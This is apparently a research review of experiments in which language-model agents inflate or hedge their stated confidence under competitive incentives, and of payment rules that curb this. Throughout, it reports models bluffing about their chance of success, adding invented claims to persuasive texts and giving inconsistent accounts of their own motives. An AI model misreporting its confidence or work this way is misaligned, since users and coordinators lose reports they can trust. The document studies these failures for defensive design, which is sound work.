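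For factual questions, the judge's instructions included a score for how much confidence an answer displayed. Puffery still fell, perhaps because the judge's accuracy scores and criticisms influenced the agents more. But a judge that favoured one agent regardless of quality greatly increased flattery.

The prompt sets up a contest and threatens the loser with removal, which gives agents a reason to boast and a strong hint about the kind of character to play. One could separate these two influences by keeping the threat but telling agents that the evaluator ignores tone and checks only facts. Boasting would then bring no benefit, so a strategic agent should stop, while one playing a ruthless contestant might continue. To test for a mistaken belief, one could also ask each agent privately how likely its answer is to be right, as a probability, and score that estimate for accuracy.

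Asking the models about their motives doesn't settle the matter. After each debate, the researchers told every agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the real result, and asked why it had competed so hard. o3 blamed the rules in 7% of cases when told it had won and in 86% when told it had lost. It was explaining the same behaviour both times, so at least one set of explanations must be unreliable.

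### Training to win over an audience

Unlike a prompt, which affects what a model reports in one conversation, training can change a model's behavior permanently. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

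| Model and task | Comparisons won against its untrained version | Texts with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, but usually from a low base. The study's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is for Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose by about three percentage points. Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more readers, so success with an audience doesn't always require falsehood. The gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated readers to people, who in a separate check preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in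 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

If pitches with an invented detail win slightly more often, more of them end up in the model's training data, and it learns to write more such pitches without planning any deception. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention a watch case's material, while the trained model described it as soft silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description.

It is less certain that the pressure to win caused the increase. Qwen's sales pitches contained more false claims after training, even though they won barely half of their comparisons. Training a model further on its own writing might make it less accurate, regardless of which pieces are selected. Training a second copy on randomly chosen pitches and comparing the two models would test this.

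One could then ask the trained and untrained models how likely each claim in a pitch is to be true. If the trained model writes "silicone" but gives the claim a 20% chance, it has learned to write things it doesn't believe. If it gives the claim 90%, the training has either changed its belief or taught it to overstate that number too. To tell these apart, one could offer the model a choice between winning a prize if the claim is true and winning the same prize with a known probability, then check whether its choices match its stated confidence.

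## Experiments that reward a language model for exaggerating

When a debater rates its chances at 80%, nobody can easily tell whether it believes the figure, because nobody knows its true chances. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by telling a language model the true figure and then rewarding it for being overrated. Models in the first study inflated their reports in a way that a receiver can undo, but in the second the inflation destroyed much of the information.

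### The true value plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues turned Crawford and Sobel's game into a test for language models. The prompt gives the model the state, both sides' payoff formulas and a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, then asks for one short message to the receiver. They originally planned to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, and later added four reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. In all, they collected 39,569 messages, using the same 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt.

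A statistical procedure stood in for a receiver that already knows the sender's habits. It was trained on some of the messages, each paired with its state, and then estimated the state behind each of the others.

In theory, a biased sender should use only a few words, such as the four-word scale for a bias of 0.04. The models instead reported a number close to the true value plus their bias. For example, when the true value was 0.60 and the bias was 0.04, a model typically reported 0.64. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. With no bias, the models reported the true value exactly.

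The table compares the models' behavior with the most informative equilibrium. Informativeness is 0 if messages reveal nothing about the state and 1 if they always show which of 20 equal bands it is in. The informativeness figures exclude Llama because 16.4% of its messages broke the format rules, above the 10% limit the researchers had set in advance.

| Bias | Words in equilibrium | Informativeness, equilibrium | Informativeness, observed | Sender's loss, equilibrium | Sender's loss, observed (median) |
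|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

Informativeness fell as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but it stayed between 1.8 and 4.5 times the equilibrium value. Pooling at the top of the scale, which *Truth and Deception* (2026) also describes, may explain a little of the fall. If a model with a bias of 0.12 reported 1 for every state above 0.88, this pooling alone would reduce informativeness only to about 0.96.

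These reports are literally false, but a receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, as with the uniform inflation in the earlier three-agent example. The exaggeration therefore gains the sender nothing. The sender's observed loss is close to the square of the bias, which is what it would lose if the receiver knew the state exactly.

Following the equilibrium would not have helped the sender, although Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe the models' departure from it as a failure to use a strategic ability. At a bias of 0.04, a sender in the four-word equilibrium loses about nine times as much as the models did. Vagueness helps a sender only if the receiver would otherwise misread its messages, and this receiver did not misread them.

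In theory, this code is unstable, because a sender that expects its message to be discounted exaggerates more to offset the discount. But the models received no feedback on their messages, so this escalation could not start. They behaved like the students in Cai and Wang's experiment who added the gap once.

Real receivers may also do worse than the statistical one. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight or discounted them too heavily. A receiver that took the models' numbers at face value would have overestimated every state by about the size of the bias, which is the result the sender was rewarded for.

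### Prompts about honesty and hints about strategy

The researchers used three main prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that told it that accurate and honest communication was important. The choice of prompt made almost no difference to how informative the messages were. Among the first four models, informativeness was 0.037 higher under the payoff prompt than under the honesty prompt by one decoding method and 0.022 lower by another.

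The models' reports could be informative without being literally truthful, because informativeness is the same whether a model always reports the state or always adds 0.04 to it. The 99.5% figure covers all three prompts, so at the smallest bias the models must have added 0.04 even when the prompt asked for honesty. That prompt still contained the payoff formula, which the models may have taken as a guide to what they should say.

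In another version, the prompt told the model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while each of the other models did so in at most 0.5%. When the researchers gave an impossible number of intervals instead, one model ignored it and used the correct intervals.

At least one model could therefore find the equilibrium without relying on the number in the prompt. It might have derived the intervals or remembered them, since Crawford and Sobel's game is a standard example in economics. Either way, the models' usual openness doesn't show that they are incapable of strategic vagueness, and a prompt that describes the strategy may be enough to elicit it.

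### An error in reading the messages

The hints also exposed a mistake in the analysis. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the boundaries of the seven equilibrium intervals to six decimal places in 80% of its messages. But the original decoder found only two distinct levels in the 200 messages and scored their informativeness at 0.17.

The decoder took the first number in each message and treated these numbers as points on one scale. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected this by decoding each format separately, reading a stated interval as its midpoint and an interval's number as a label. With the corrected decoder, they found six levels and an informativeness of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also added a check that involves no statistical estimate, in which they searched each message for an interval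 and compared it with the correct intervals.

They had found a similar problem with a decoder based on sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. This kind of decoder can't reliably recover the value of a string such as "0.0592". It gave the first four models an average informativeness of 0.30 across the positive biases, compared with 0.86 for the main decoder, which read the stated numbers. An average of 0.30 would have suggested that the models followed the theory almost exactly, since the equilibrium average is 0.32. But the embedding decoder also did badly on messages from unbiased senders, most of which stated the truth, so the low average was clearly due to the decoder.

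A coordinating program can make the same mistakes if agents choose their own format. It might read the first number in an agent's report as its confidence when that number is the lower end of a range, then record the agent as unreliable. Requiring one number in a fixed field is a simple precaution.

### A game in which failure can look like bad luck

The sender in Crawford and Sobel's game wants the receiver to overrate it by a fixed amount, whereas the agent that Arghal and colleagues study just wants to be given the work. A user has two tasks in sequence, each worth 1 to her if completed. She can do each task herself, which takes effort worth 0.50 and is certain to succeed, or pay the agent 0.10 and risk failure. Delegating is therefore worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 0.60.

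The agent's chance of success is 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. Only the agent knows which kind of task it has, and it reports one of these two numbers. It collects the fee whether or not it succeeds.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, while a less able one finds only 20% easy. The user has to delegate a task to learn whether the agent would have succeeded at it, so an agent that reports 0.15 loses the fee but can't be seen to fail.

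If the user expects even strategic agents to report truthfully, she believes that every report of 0.85 comes from an easy task. When an agent that reported 0.85 fails, she attributes the failure to chance, since 15% of easy tasks fail, and her opinion of the agent's honesty doesn't change. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report 0.85 and collect the fee without losing trust. If it reports 0.15, it gives up the fee and reveals that it found the task hard, which makes it look less able. So honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round.

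In the second round, strategic agents have no future reputation to protect, so in the equilibria that matter here they always report 0.85 if the user might accept it. Her best response depends on how many agents are honest. Suppose she thinks that half are honest, half are able, and the two traits are unrelated. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy and 50 are hard. All agents report 0.85 on easy tasks, and strategic agents also report it on their 25 hard ones. Agents succeed at 61.7% of these 75 tasks, so she delegates them. If only 40% of agents were honest, the success rate on tasks reported at 0.85 would fall to 58.8%, and she would do every task herself, so honest agents would lose work along with strategic ones.

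### When the agent always bluffs and when it sometimes does

In the first round, a strategic agent with a hard task weighs the fee it could get now against the fee for the second task. Arghal and colleagues weight the first fee by δ and the second by 1 − δ. They show that the outcome depends on how the user would react to the result if every strategic agent reported 0.85. The table assumes that she delegates after a high report in the first round and not after a low one.

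| The user would keep trusting the agent | Strategic agent's reports on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| after success or failure | always 0.85 |
| only after success | always 0.85 if δ is above 0.46, otherwise sometimes |
| after neither | always 0.85 if δ is above 0.50, otherwise sometimes |

The 0.46 in the middle row comes from comparing the expected fees from an honest report and a bluff. If every strategic agent bluffs, an agent that reports 0.15 must be honest, so the user will trust it in the second round and it is certain to earn the second fee. An agent that bluffs is certain to earn the first fee but earns the second only if it succeeds, with probability 0.15. Bluffing is better when δ + 0.15(1 − δ) > 1 − δ, or δ > 0.46.

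Below that level, the agent can't always bluff, because telling the truth would then earn more reward. It can't always tell the truth either, because the user would then excuse its failures, which would make bluffing worthwhile. When the user thinks that half of agents are honest and half are able, the agent bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks in equilibrium. At that rate, a report of 0.15 raises the user's belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 74%, but lowers her estimate of how often it finds tasks easy from 50% to 32%. Together, these changes leave her indifferent between trusting it in the second round and not. She then trusts it just often enough to make bluffing and honesty equally rewarding for the agent.

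Once δ is below 0.46, making the agent care more about the future doesn't reduce bluffing further. It only changes how often the user trusts the agent afterwards. In Zollman and colleagues' model of partly honest signals, a heavier penalty likewise changed how many claims the receiver accepted but not the rate of bluffing.

A better reputation can make the agent less honest. If the user is 90% sure that the agent is honest and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is able, she still trusts it after a failure. A strategic agent with this reputation therefore always bluffs, however much it values the second fee.

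### When the agent hides that a task is easy

Under-reporting in this game means reporting 0.15 on an easy task. It can benefit the model only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one.

Honest agents always report 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. Strategic agents can reverse the meaning of these reports only if they outnumber honest agents, so Arghal and colleagues find under-reporting in equilibrium only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest. In these equilibria, strategic agents report 0.15 on every easy task and 0.85 on some hard ones, so under-reporting never occurs without inflation.

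Agents and users seem unlikely to arrive at this reversed code when the numbers already have a familiar meaning. The result also concerns agents that want the work, and an agent that wants to avoid a task has a much simpler reason to understate its chances of success.

### How a language model played the game

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, though they name it only in an appendix and call it "the LLM agent" in the main text. In the prompt, they gave the model its true chance of success, the user's beliefs about it and the weight on each fee. They varied the beliefs and weights to create 100 situations, and in each one they asked for 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one.

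The model reported 0.85 on 98.3% of easy tasks and on 56.0% of hard ones, which it would probably fail. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, so these false reports can't be the result of an error in estimating its ability.

However, the prompt also described the model as "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY", stated that a strategic agent's report need not match its true chance, and instructed it to maximise its total fees. The experiment therefore shows how the model plays a role in which bluffing is allowed and profitable, not how often it would bluff with a similar incentive but without that description. These instructions also don't explain why 44% of its reports on hard tasks were truthful.

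The next table shows how often the model bluffed on hard tasks in the situations where the user would initially trust a high report.

| Situation | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Trust survives a failure: equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A failure ends trust: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
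| A failure ends trust: equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

The model behaved almost the same way in both situations, as if one failure could always end the user's trust. Its bluffing rose between δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.65 even when its reputation was safe and the theory predicts no change.

The model's fee estimates support this explanation. Before choosing a report, it had to estimate the fee it would get in each round after either report. When the user was certain to accept a high report, its estimates implied only a 68% chance that she would. When the second fee was guaranteed, its estimate was less than half the actual amount. When its estimates favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

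The model's restraint therefore seems to come largely from underestimating how trusting the user is. If so, a model that understood the game better would bluff more. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model gave its estimates and its report in the same reply and could have adjusted the estimates to fit the report.

How often the model bluffed also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Across five prompts, it bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, with the main prompt giving the lowest rate. A sixth prompt described only the payoffs and left the user's aims unclear. The model then often assumed that a strategic agent had to report the opposite of the truth, so the researchers didn't use those results.

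### The same incentive on real questions

In practice, an agent has to estimate its own chance of being right. Arghal and colleagues therefore gave gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions, asking each one both on its own and as the first round of the game. The model could report any confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
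|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence (the difference) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right, minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct among reports of 0.90 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |
| Share of reports that were multiples of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Overconfidence doubled. About a third of the increase came from higher reported confidence and the rest from less accurate answers, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to strategic misreporting. Accuracy still fell when the researchers shortened the prompt, allowed longer replies and removed the instruction to reason, and they couldn't identify the cause.

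The loss of discrimination matters more to a receiver because recalibration can't restore it. The model could use three decimal places, but 56% of its reports in the game were exactly 1, so a receiver can't rank those answers.

In this experiment, the model answered each question again under each prompt, and the two prompts differed in much more than the payoff. Some of the lost discrimination could come from having to solve a mathematics problem and reason about the game in the same short reply. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, kept the answer fixed when they changed the incentive and included a neutral version for comparison.

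Another of the study's figures probably overstates the effect. On questions where the model reported confidence below 0.6 when asked plainly, it reported at least 0.6 in the game 65% of the time. But its reports vary between askings, and some of the plain reports were low only by chance. On those questions, a second report would tend to be higher even without an incentive. Asking each question twice without the incentive would show how much of the 65% is due to this variation.

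### What the bluffs cost the user

To measure the harm, Arghal and colleagues calculated how much a user would gain from an honest agent compared with doing every task herself. They then calculated how much of that gain she would lose if strategic agents bluffed as often as gpt-oss-120b did when it knew its true chance of success. A user who believes every report would lose 68% of that gain on average.

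A user who knows how common strategic agents are and how often they bluff can avoid some of this loss by refusing high reports when too many are likely to be false, but 71% of the loss remains. If an honest agent would bring a gain of 100, the trusting user loses about 68 of it and the well-informed user loses about 48.

Knowing the bluffing rate can't restore the full gain. Suppose, for example, that strategic agents handle 100 tasks, half of them easy. At the model's measured rates, they report 0.85 on about 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. Compared with doing the work herself, the user gains 0.25 on average by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If she believes the reports, she loses slightly more on the 28 bluffs than she gains on the 49 easy tasks.

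If she knows about the bluffing, she can work out that tasks reported at "0.85" succeed just under 60% of the time, so she does better to refuse them all. She avoids a loss but gets none of the 12.5 that honest reports would have brought her, because she can't tell which tasks are easy.

The 68% figure depends on several assumptions. About two thirds of the trusting user's loss comes from the second round, where the researchers had no data and assumed that strategic agents always bluff. They also assumed that less able agents behave like a model whose prompt described it as highly able. In a smaller test, the model bluffed about 11 percentage points less often when the prompt described it as less able. On the other hand, the main prompt led to the smallest loss of those tested, and the worst prompt led to a loss of 85%.

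The share of able agents also makes a large difference. If all agents are strategic, a trusting user is better off without them unless at least 64% are able. Even when all are able, she loses 36% of the possible gain to bluffing. When more than 73% are able, a trusting user does better on average than a sceptical one who knows the bluffing rate but misjudges what kinds of agents she faces, because the sceptical user turns down too much good work.

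### Why only one kind of inflation can be undone

The receiver's knowledge doesn't explain the difference between the studies. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' decoder learned how each model reported under each bias, which made its task easier. But a decoder given only the fact that the four positive biases were equally common could subtract their average, 0.0625, and still be wrong by less than 0.06 on reports that followed the usual pattern. In the Confidence Game, even a user who knows the bluffing rate and the mix of agents can't recover most of what she has lost.

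The number of possible reports matters more. If agents with chances of success of 0.85 and 0.15 each added 0.12, they would report 0.97 and 0.27, and the user could easily tell them apart. If they can report only 0.85 or 0.15, an agent with a hard task can exaggerate only by sending the same report as an agent with an easy one. A coordinator that asks agents to choose between "confident" and "not confident" creates this problem by allowing only two reports.

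A finer scale doesn't solve the problem if the payoff rewards the highest report. Crawford and Sobel's sender wants to exaggerate only up to a point, but the agent in the Confidence Game has no reason to stop. An agent with a chance of 0.15 gains nothing by reporting 0.27, because the user will still refuse it. It has to report at least 0.60 to be accepted, and it loses nothing by reporting more. The results on mathematics questions fit this explanation, since more than half of the model's reports were 1 even though it had a continuous scale.

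The payoff is therefore the most likely reason the results differ, and the two-valued scale probably made the loss worse in the main experiment. But the studies tested different models with different prompts, so neither cause is certain. To separate them, researchers could tell one model its exact chance, let it report any number, and vary only the payoff, rewarding it either for being overrated by a fixed amount or for collecting a fee. If it added a constant in the first case and reported nearly 1 in the second, the payoff would be responsible.

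Both studies have a single sender. The agent in the Confidence Game has to persuade the user that its chance of success is above 0.60. A truthful agent with an easy task meets this fixed threshold. If the agent had to beat a rival's report instead, the threshold would rise whenever the rival exaggerated, and even an agent with a true chance of 0.85 could lose the task by reporting that number.

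## Scoring and payment when confidence decides who is selected

The agent in the Confidence Game collected its fee even when it failed. A coordinator that can check results could instead pay for accurate reports, for example by paying 1 minus the Brier score. An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.60 then expects 0.76 for an honest report, and overstating by an amount d lowers this by d². Reporting honestly is therefore best for an agent that cares only about this payment. When agents compete, they also care about winning something else, such as a prize for the best score or the task itself.

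### Contests that only the best score wins

Organisers of forecasting tournaments usually rank entrants by score and reward only those at the top. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only when the event doesn't happen, which by that forecaster's own estimate is 20% of the time. If the first forecaster reports 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, or 80% of the time. The exaggeration lowers their expected score by only 0.0225 but quadruples their chance of winning.

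*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their score. They typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1, so they can look overconfident even if their beliefs are well calibrated. A decision maker who understands the exaggeration can correct for it. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, also took his rivals into account. He told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

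In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) showed that honesty does not necessarily pay even when a contest covers many events, contrary to what forecasters have often assumed. The best forecaster may gain by sounding less sure. This can happen when one forecaster knows that each of 50 independent events has a 60% chance, while the rivals know nothing and report 50% every time.

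| Informed forecaster's report | Chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|
| 0.60 (honest) | 77% |
| 0.55 | 84% |
| 0.51 | 90% |

The honest forecaster loses if 23 or more of the events fail to happen, while one who reports 0.51 loses only if 25 or more do. Hedging lowers the expected score but protects the lead against bad luck. The rivals would adapt to this, so the figures don't describe an equilibrium. But Monroe and colleagues proved that adding events does not make reports approximately truthful in contests like this one. They also found that two contestants will be roughly truthful if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will report.

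A coordinator that ranked agents by Brier score and gave work only to the top one could push weak agents to exaggerate and the strongest to hedge.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a deterministic rule can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has finitely many possible results, while an entrant has infinitely many probabilities to choose from, so some false reports must do as well as the true one. Their remedy is a lottery in which each of n forecasters wins with probability

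1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so they can improve their odds only by raising their own expected score, which is highest under a proper scoring rule when they report honestly. The formula adapts an idea from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which proposed paying each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. In the two-forecaster example, the one who believes 80% expects to win the lottery 50.5% of the time by reporting honestly and 49.4% of the time by reporting 95%.

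Those odds are close to a coin toss, a drawback accepted here to keep reports honest. In a contest on one event with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. For many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then slowly approaches certainty as the number of events grows. Suppose every event has an 80% chance, and one forecaster always reports 0.8 while the other always reports 0.9. Picking the better forecaster with 95% probability takes about 27,000 events with the lotteries. Comparing total scores would take about 170, if the forecasters still reported honestly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) relaxes the honesty requirement, accepting contests in which forecasters may misreport slightly but never gain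 by misreporting more.

The winner of these contests is determined after the outcomes are known, but a coordinator has to assign a task beforehand. The coordinator could use such a lottery to award a bonus or next month's contract, but not to assign the task the report is about.

### A lump gain against a small penalty

When the report determines who gets the task, an agent can gain by overstating its confidence, even under a proper score. Suppose an agent believes its chance of success is 0.60, needs to report at least 0.75 to be selected, and values selection at 0.05. Overstating by 0.15 lowers its expected score by 0.0225, so it gains a net 0.0275 by lying.

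In general, if the score has weight η, an agent that falls short of the cutoff by d gains from crossing it whenever the benefit b exceeds ηd². With a benefit of 0.05 and a weight of 1, every agent less than 0.22 below the cutoff gains from lying. A weight above 2.2 would deter the agent in the example, but deterring one that falls short by only 0.01 would take a weight of 500. The penalty shrinks with the square of the lie, but the benefit of crossing the cutoff stays the same however small the lie is. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to prove that no finite weight is enough to deter every agent.

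In the experiment described earlier, six agents (four built on small Qwen3 models and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro) competed for two places by reporting how likely their search results were to be relevant. Being selected was worth 1, as much as the whole range of the score, so an agent would gain from almost any overstatement that secured it a place. Besides the rises in confidence already given, the table shows how many agents originally below the cutoff crossed it.

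| Announced reward | Average rise in confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 0 | 0% |
| Selection only | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection plus Brier score | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The score removed two thirds of the inflation but less than half of the crossings, since it barely deters agents close to the cutoff.

### Deducting the benefit

If an agent benefits from a decision in a way the score ignores, the coordinator can subtract that benefit from the agent's payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in a park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. The hall's owner gives the weather forecaster a kickback if the mayor rents it, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating the chance of rain. The mayor can pay the forecaster a proper score and deduct the value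 of the kickback whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster's incentives depend only on the score.

Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as she promises to deduct whatever the expert gains from her decision.

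The forecaster may still prefer to stay silent. If the mayor is likely to rent the hall anyway, a silent forecaster keeps the kickback and avoids the deduction. Guaranteeing participation can require payments as large as the expert's greatest possible loss from an unwelcome decision. Boutilier therefore suggests choosing experts who have little stake in the decision, whose interests align well with the decision maker's, or who can't refuse to take part. A coordinator can often make agents report by giving no work to those that don't.

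### Charging an agent for the rival it displaces

Zhou and colleagues tested Boutilier's rule, which they call compensated proper scoring, against their own rule, audited pivot scoring. Their rule adds a credit that a selected agent receives if its answer proves right, and a charge that it pays for displacing others. The coordinator bases the charge on how much more the other agents' reports would have been worth under the best selection it could have made without that agent.

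The table applies all three rules to the earlier agent, whose chance of success is 0.60. One place is available, worth 1 if its holder succeeds, and the best rival has reported just under 0.75.

| Expected payoff | Reports 0.60, not selected | Reports 0.75, selected |
|---|---|---|
| Brier payment | 0.7600 | 0.7375 |
| Benefit of selection | 0 | +0.0500 |
| **Total under ordinary scoring** | **0.7600** | **0.7875** |
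| Deduction of the benefit | 0 | −0.0500 |
| **Total under compensated scoring** | **0.7600** | **0.7375** |
| Credit for its own success | 0 | +0.6000 |
| Charge for displacing the rival | 0 | −0.7500 |
| **Total under audited pivot scoring** | **0.7600** | **0.5875** |

Replacing a rival that has a 0.75 chance of success with an agent that has a 0.60 chance loses the coordinator 0.15 of a success on average, and the last two terms deduct that loss from the agent's payment. If the agent's chance were really 0.80, the same terms would add 0.05 to its payment, which is how much its chance exceeds the rival's.

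An agent does best by reporting honestly under both new rules, but lying loses more under audited pivot scoring. An agent that lies to make up a shortfall of d loses d² under compensated scoring and d + d² under audited pivot scoring. With a shortfall of 0.01, the losses are 0.0001 and 0.0101. An agent that slightly misjudges its payoffs could easily overlook the smaller loss.

The credit and the charge can't replace the Brier payment, because on their own they make every report that leads to the right selection equally good. In one of Zhou and colleagues' instances, an agent whose belief was 0.165 could have done equally well by reporting anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without the Brier payment, which makes 0.165 the single best report.

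The coordinator can audit a random sample of answers, 30% by default, instead of checking them all. It divides the payments that depend on outcomes by 0.3, so that on average they equal what it would pay if it checked every answer. The sample has to include rejected answers, and an agent's report must not affect its chance of an audit.

### Language models with a payoff calculator

In the next test, the researchers gave the models a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report. The calculator did not mark the best report, and the models still chose which one to submit.

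| Rule | Average distance from original confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Brier score (lower is better) | Queries with the same selection as the original confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.729 | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 0.412 | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 0.403 | 85.5% |

Under ordinary scoring, the models misreported more when they had the calculator. Without it, reports differed from the original confidence by 0.225 on average, and 51.6% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. With it, the models could see how much a lie would earn, and they chose the best-paying report 78.3% of the time. The prompts with the calculator also listed the rivals' reports, which may explain part of the increase. Still, some of the models' restraint without the calculator probably came from failing to work out what paid.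 The model in the Confidence Game seemed to hold back for a similar reason.

Both new rules nearly eliminated the distortion, but the models only had to read a table correctly to report honestly. They had access to their original confidence, and the calculator showed that reporting it gave the highest payoff. Zhou and colleagues did not test either rule on models without the calculator, so it is unknown whether a description of the payments would be enough.

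With language models, compensated scoring reproduced the original selection 7 percentage points more often than audited pivot scoring. In theory, audited pivot scoring should tolerate mistakes better, and it did when a program replaced the language models. With exact payoffs, the program reported honestly under both rules. When the researchers added random errors to its payoff estimates, it changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. Closing that gap required giving the Brier score about eight times the weight in compensated scoring, which multiplies those payments by eight and their variance by 64. The language models, however, found the best-paying report less often under audited pivot scoring (86.7% of the time, against 93.7% under compensated scoring). The choice between the rules therefore depends on what kind of errors an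 agent makes, and the models' errors evidently didn't resemble random noise.

The same program also showed that dishonest reports can lead to worse selections. Six specialists diagnosed 50 database failures, and the coordinator forwarded the findings of two. The selection met the benchmark's criterion 62.7% of the time under ordinary scoring and 90.7% under audited pivot scoring.

Payment rules can't improve the beliefs behind the reports, and better-calibrated beliefs don't always improve selection. When Zhou and colleagues let the search agents revise their confidence together, the agents' Brier score improved from 0.414 to 0.198 (lower is better). But the coordinator then selected worse documents, and the ranking-quality score fell from 0.453 to 0.364.

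### Where the guarantees break

The coordinator has to know what selection is worth to each agent. The experiment set this value at 1. When the researchers made the true benefit 5% larger or smaller than the deduction, the share of the program's selections that matched the honest ones fell from 100% to about 15% under compensated scoring and to 46.5% under audited pivot scoring. The difference follows from the formulas. An uncompensated benefit of 0.05 gives agents up to 0.22 below the cutoff a reason to overstate their confidence under the first rule, but only those up to about 0.05 below it under the second, for a place of full value. If the coordinator deducts too much, selection becomes a loss and agents understate their confidence to avoid it.

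These match rates may overstate the damage. Boutilier points out that agents are most tempted to lie when the decision maker is almost indifferent. If a small lie puts an agent with a 0.73 chance of success ahead of one with 0.75, the coordinator picks the wrong agent but loses little. Large hidden benefits are more dangerous. An operator might gain customers or useful data from each task, which the coordinator couldn't measure. The guarantee also assumes that agents care only about the current round. If being selected today brings more work next month, the coordinator has to estimate and deduct that benefit too.

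Auditing only some answers makes payments riskier. With an audit rate of 10%, the coordinator multiplies the payments for each audited answer by ten, and in more than half of the rounds it audits nobody. The variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the search task and 30 times in the database task. Agents that care only about their average payment will ignore this, but a cautious operator would prefer reports closer to 0.5, where the Brier payment is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Witkowski and colleagues' lottery avoids this problem because entrants can affect only their chance of winning a single prize.

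The coordinator can audit rejected answers only if they exist. The search agents had all produced their results before reporting their confidence. If only the selected agent normally does the work, the coordinator would have to pay some rejected agents to do the task as well.

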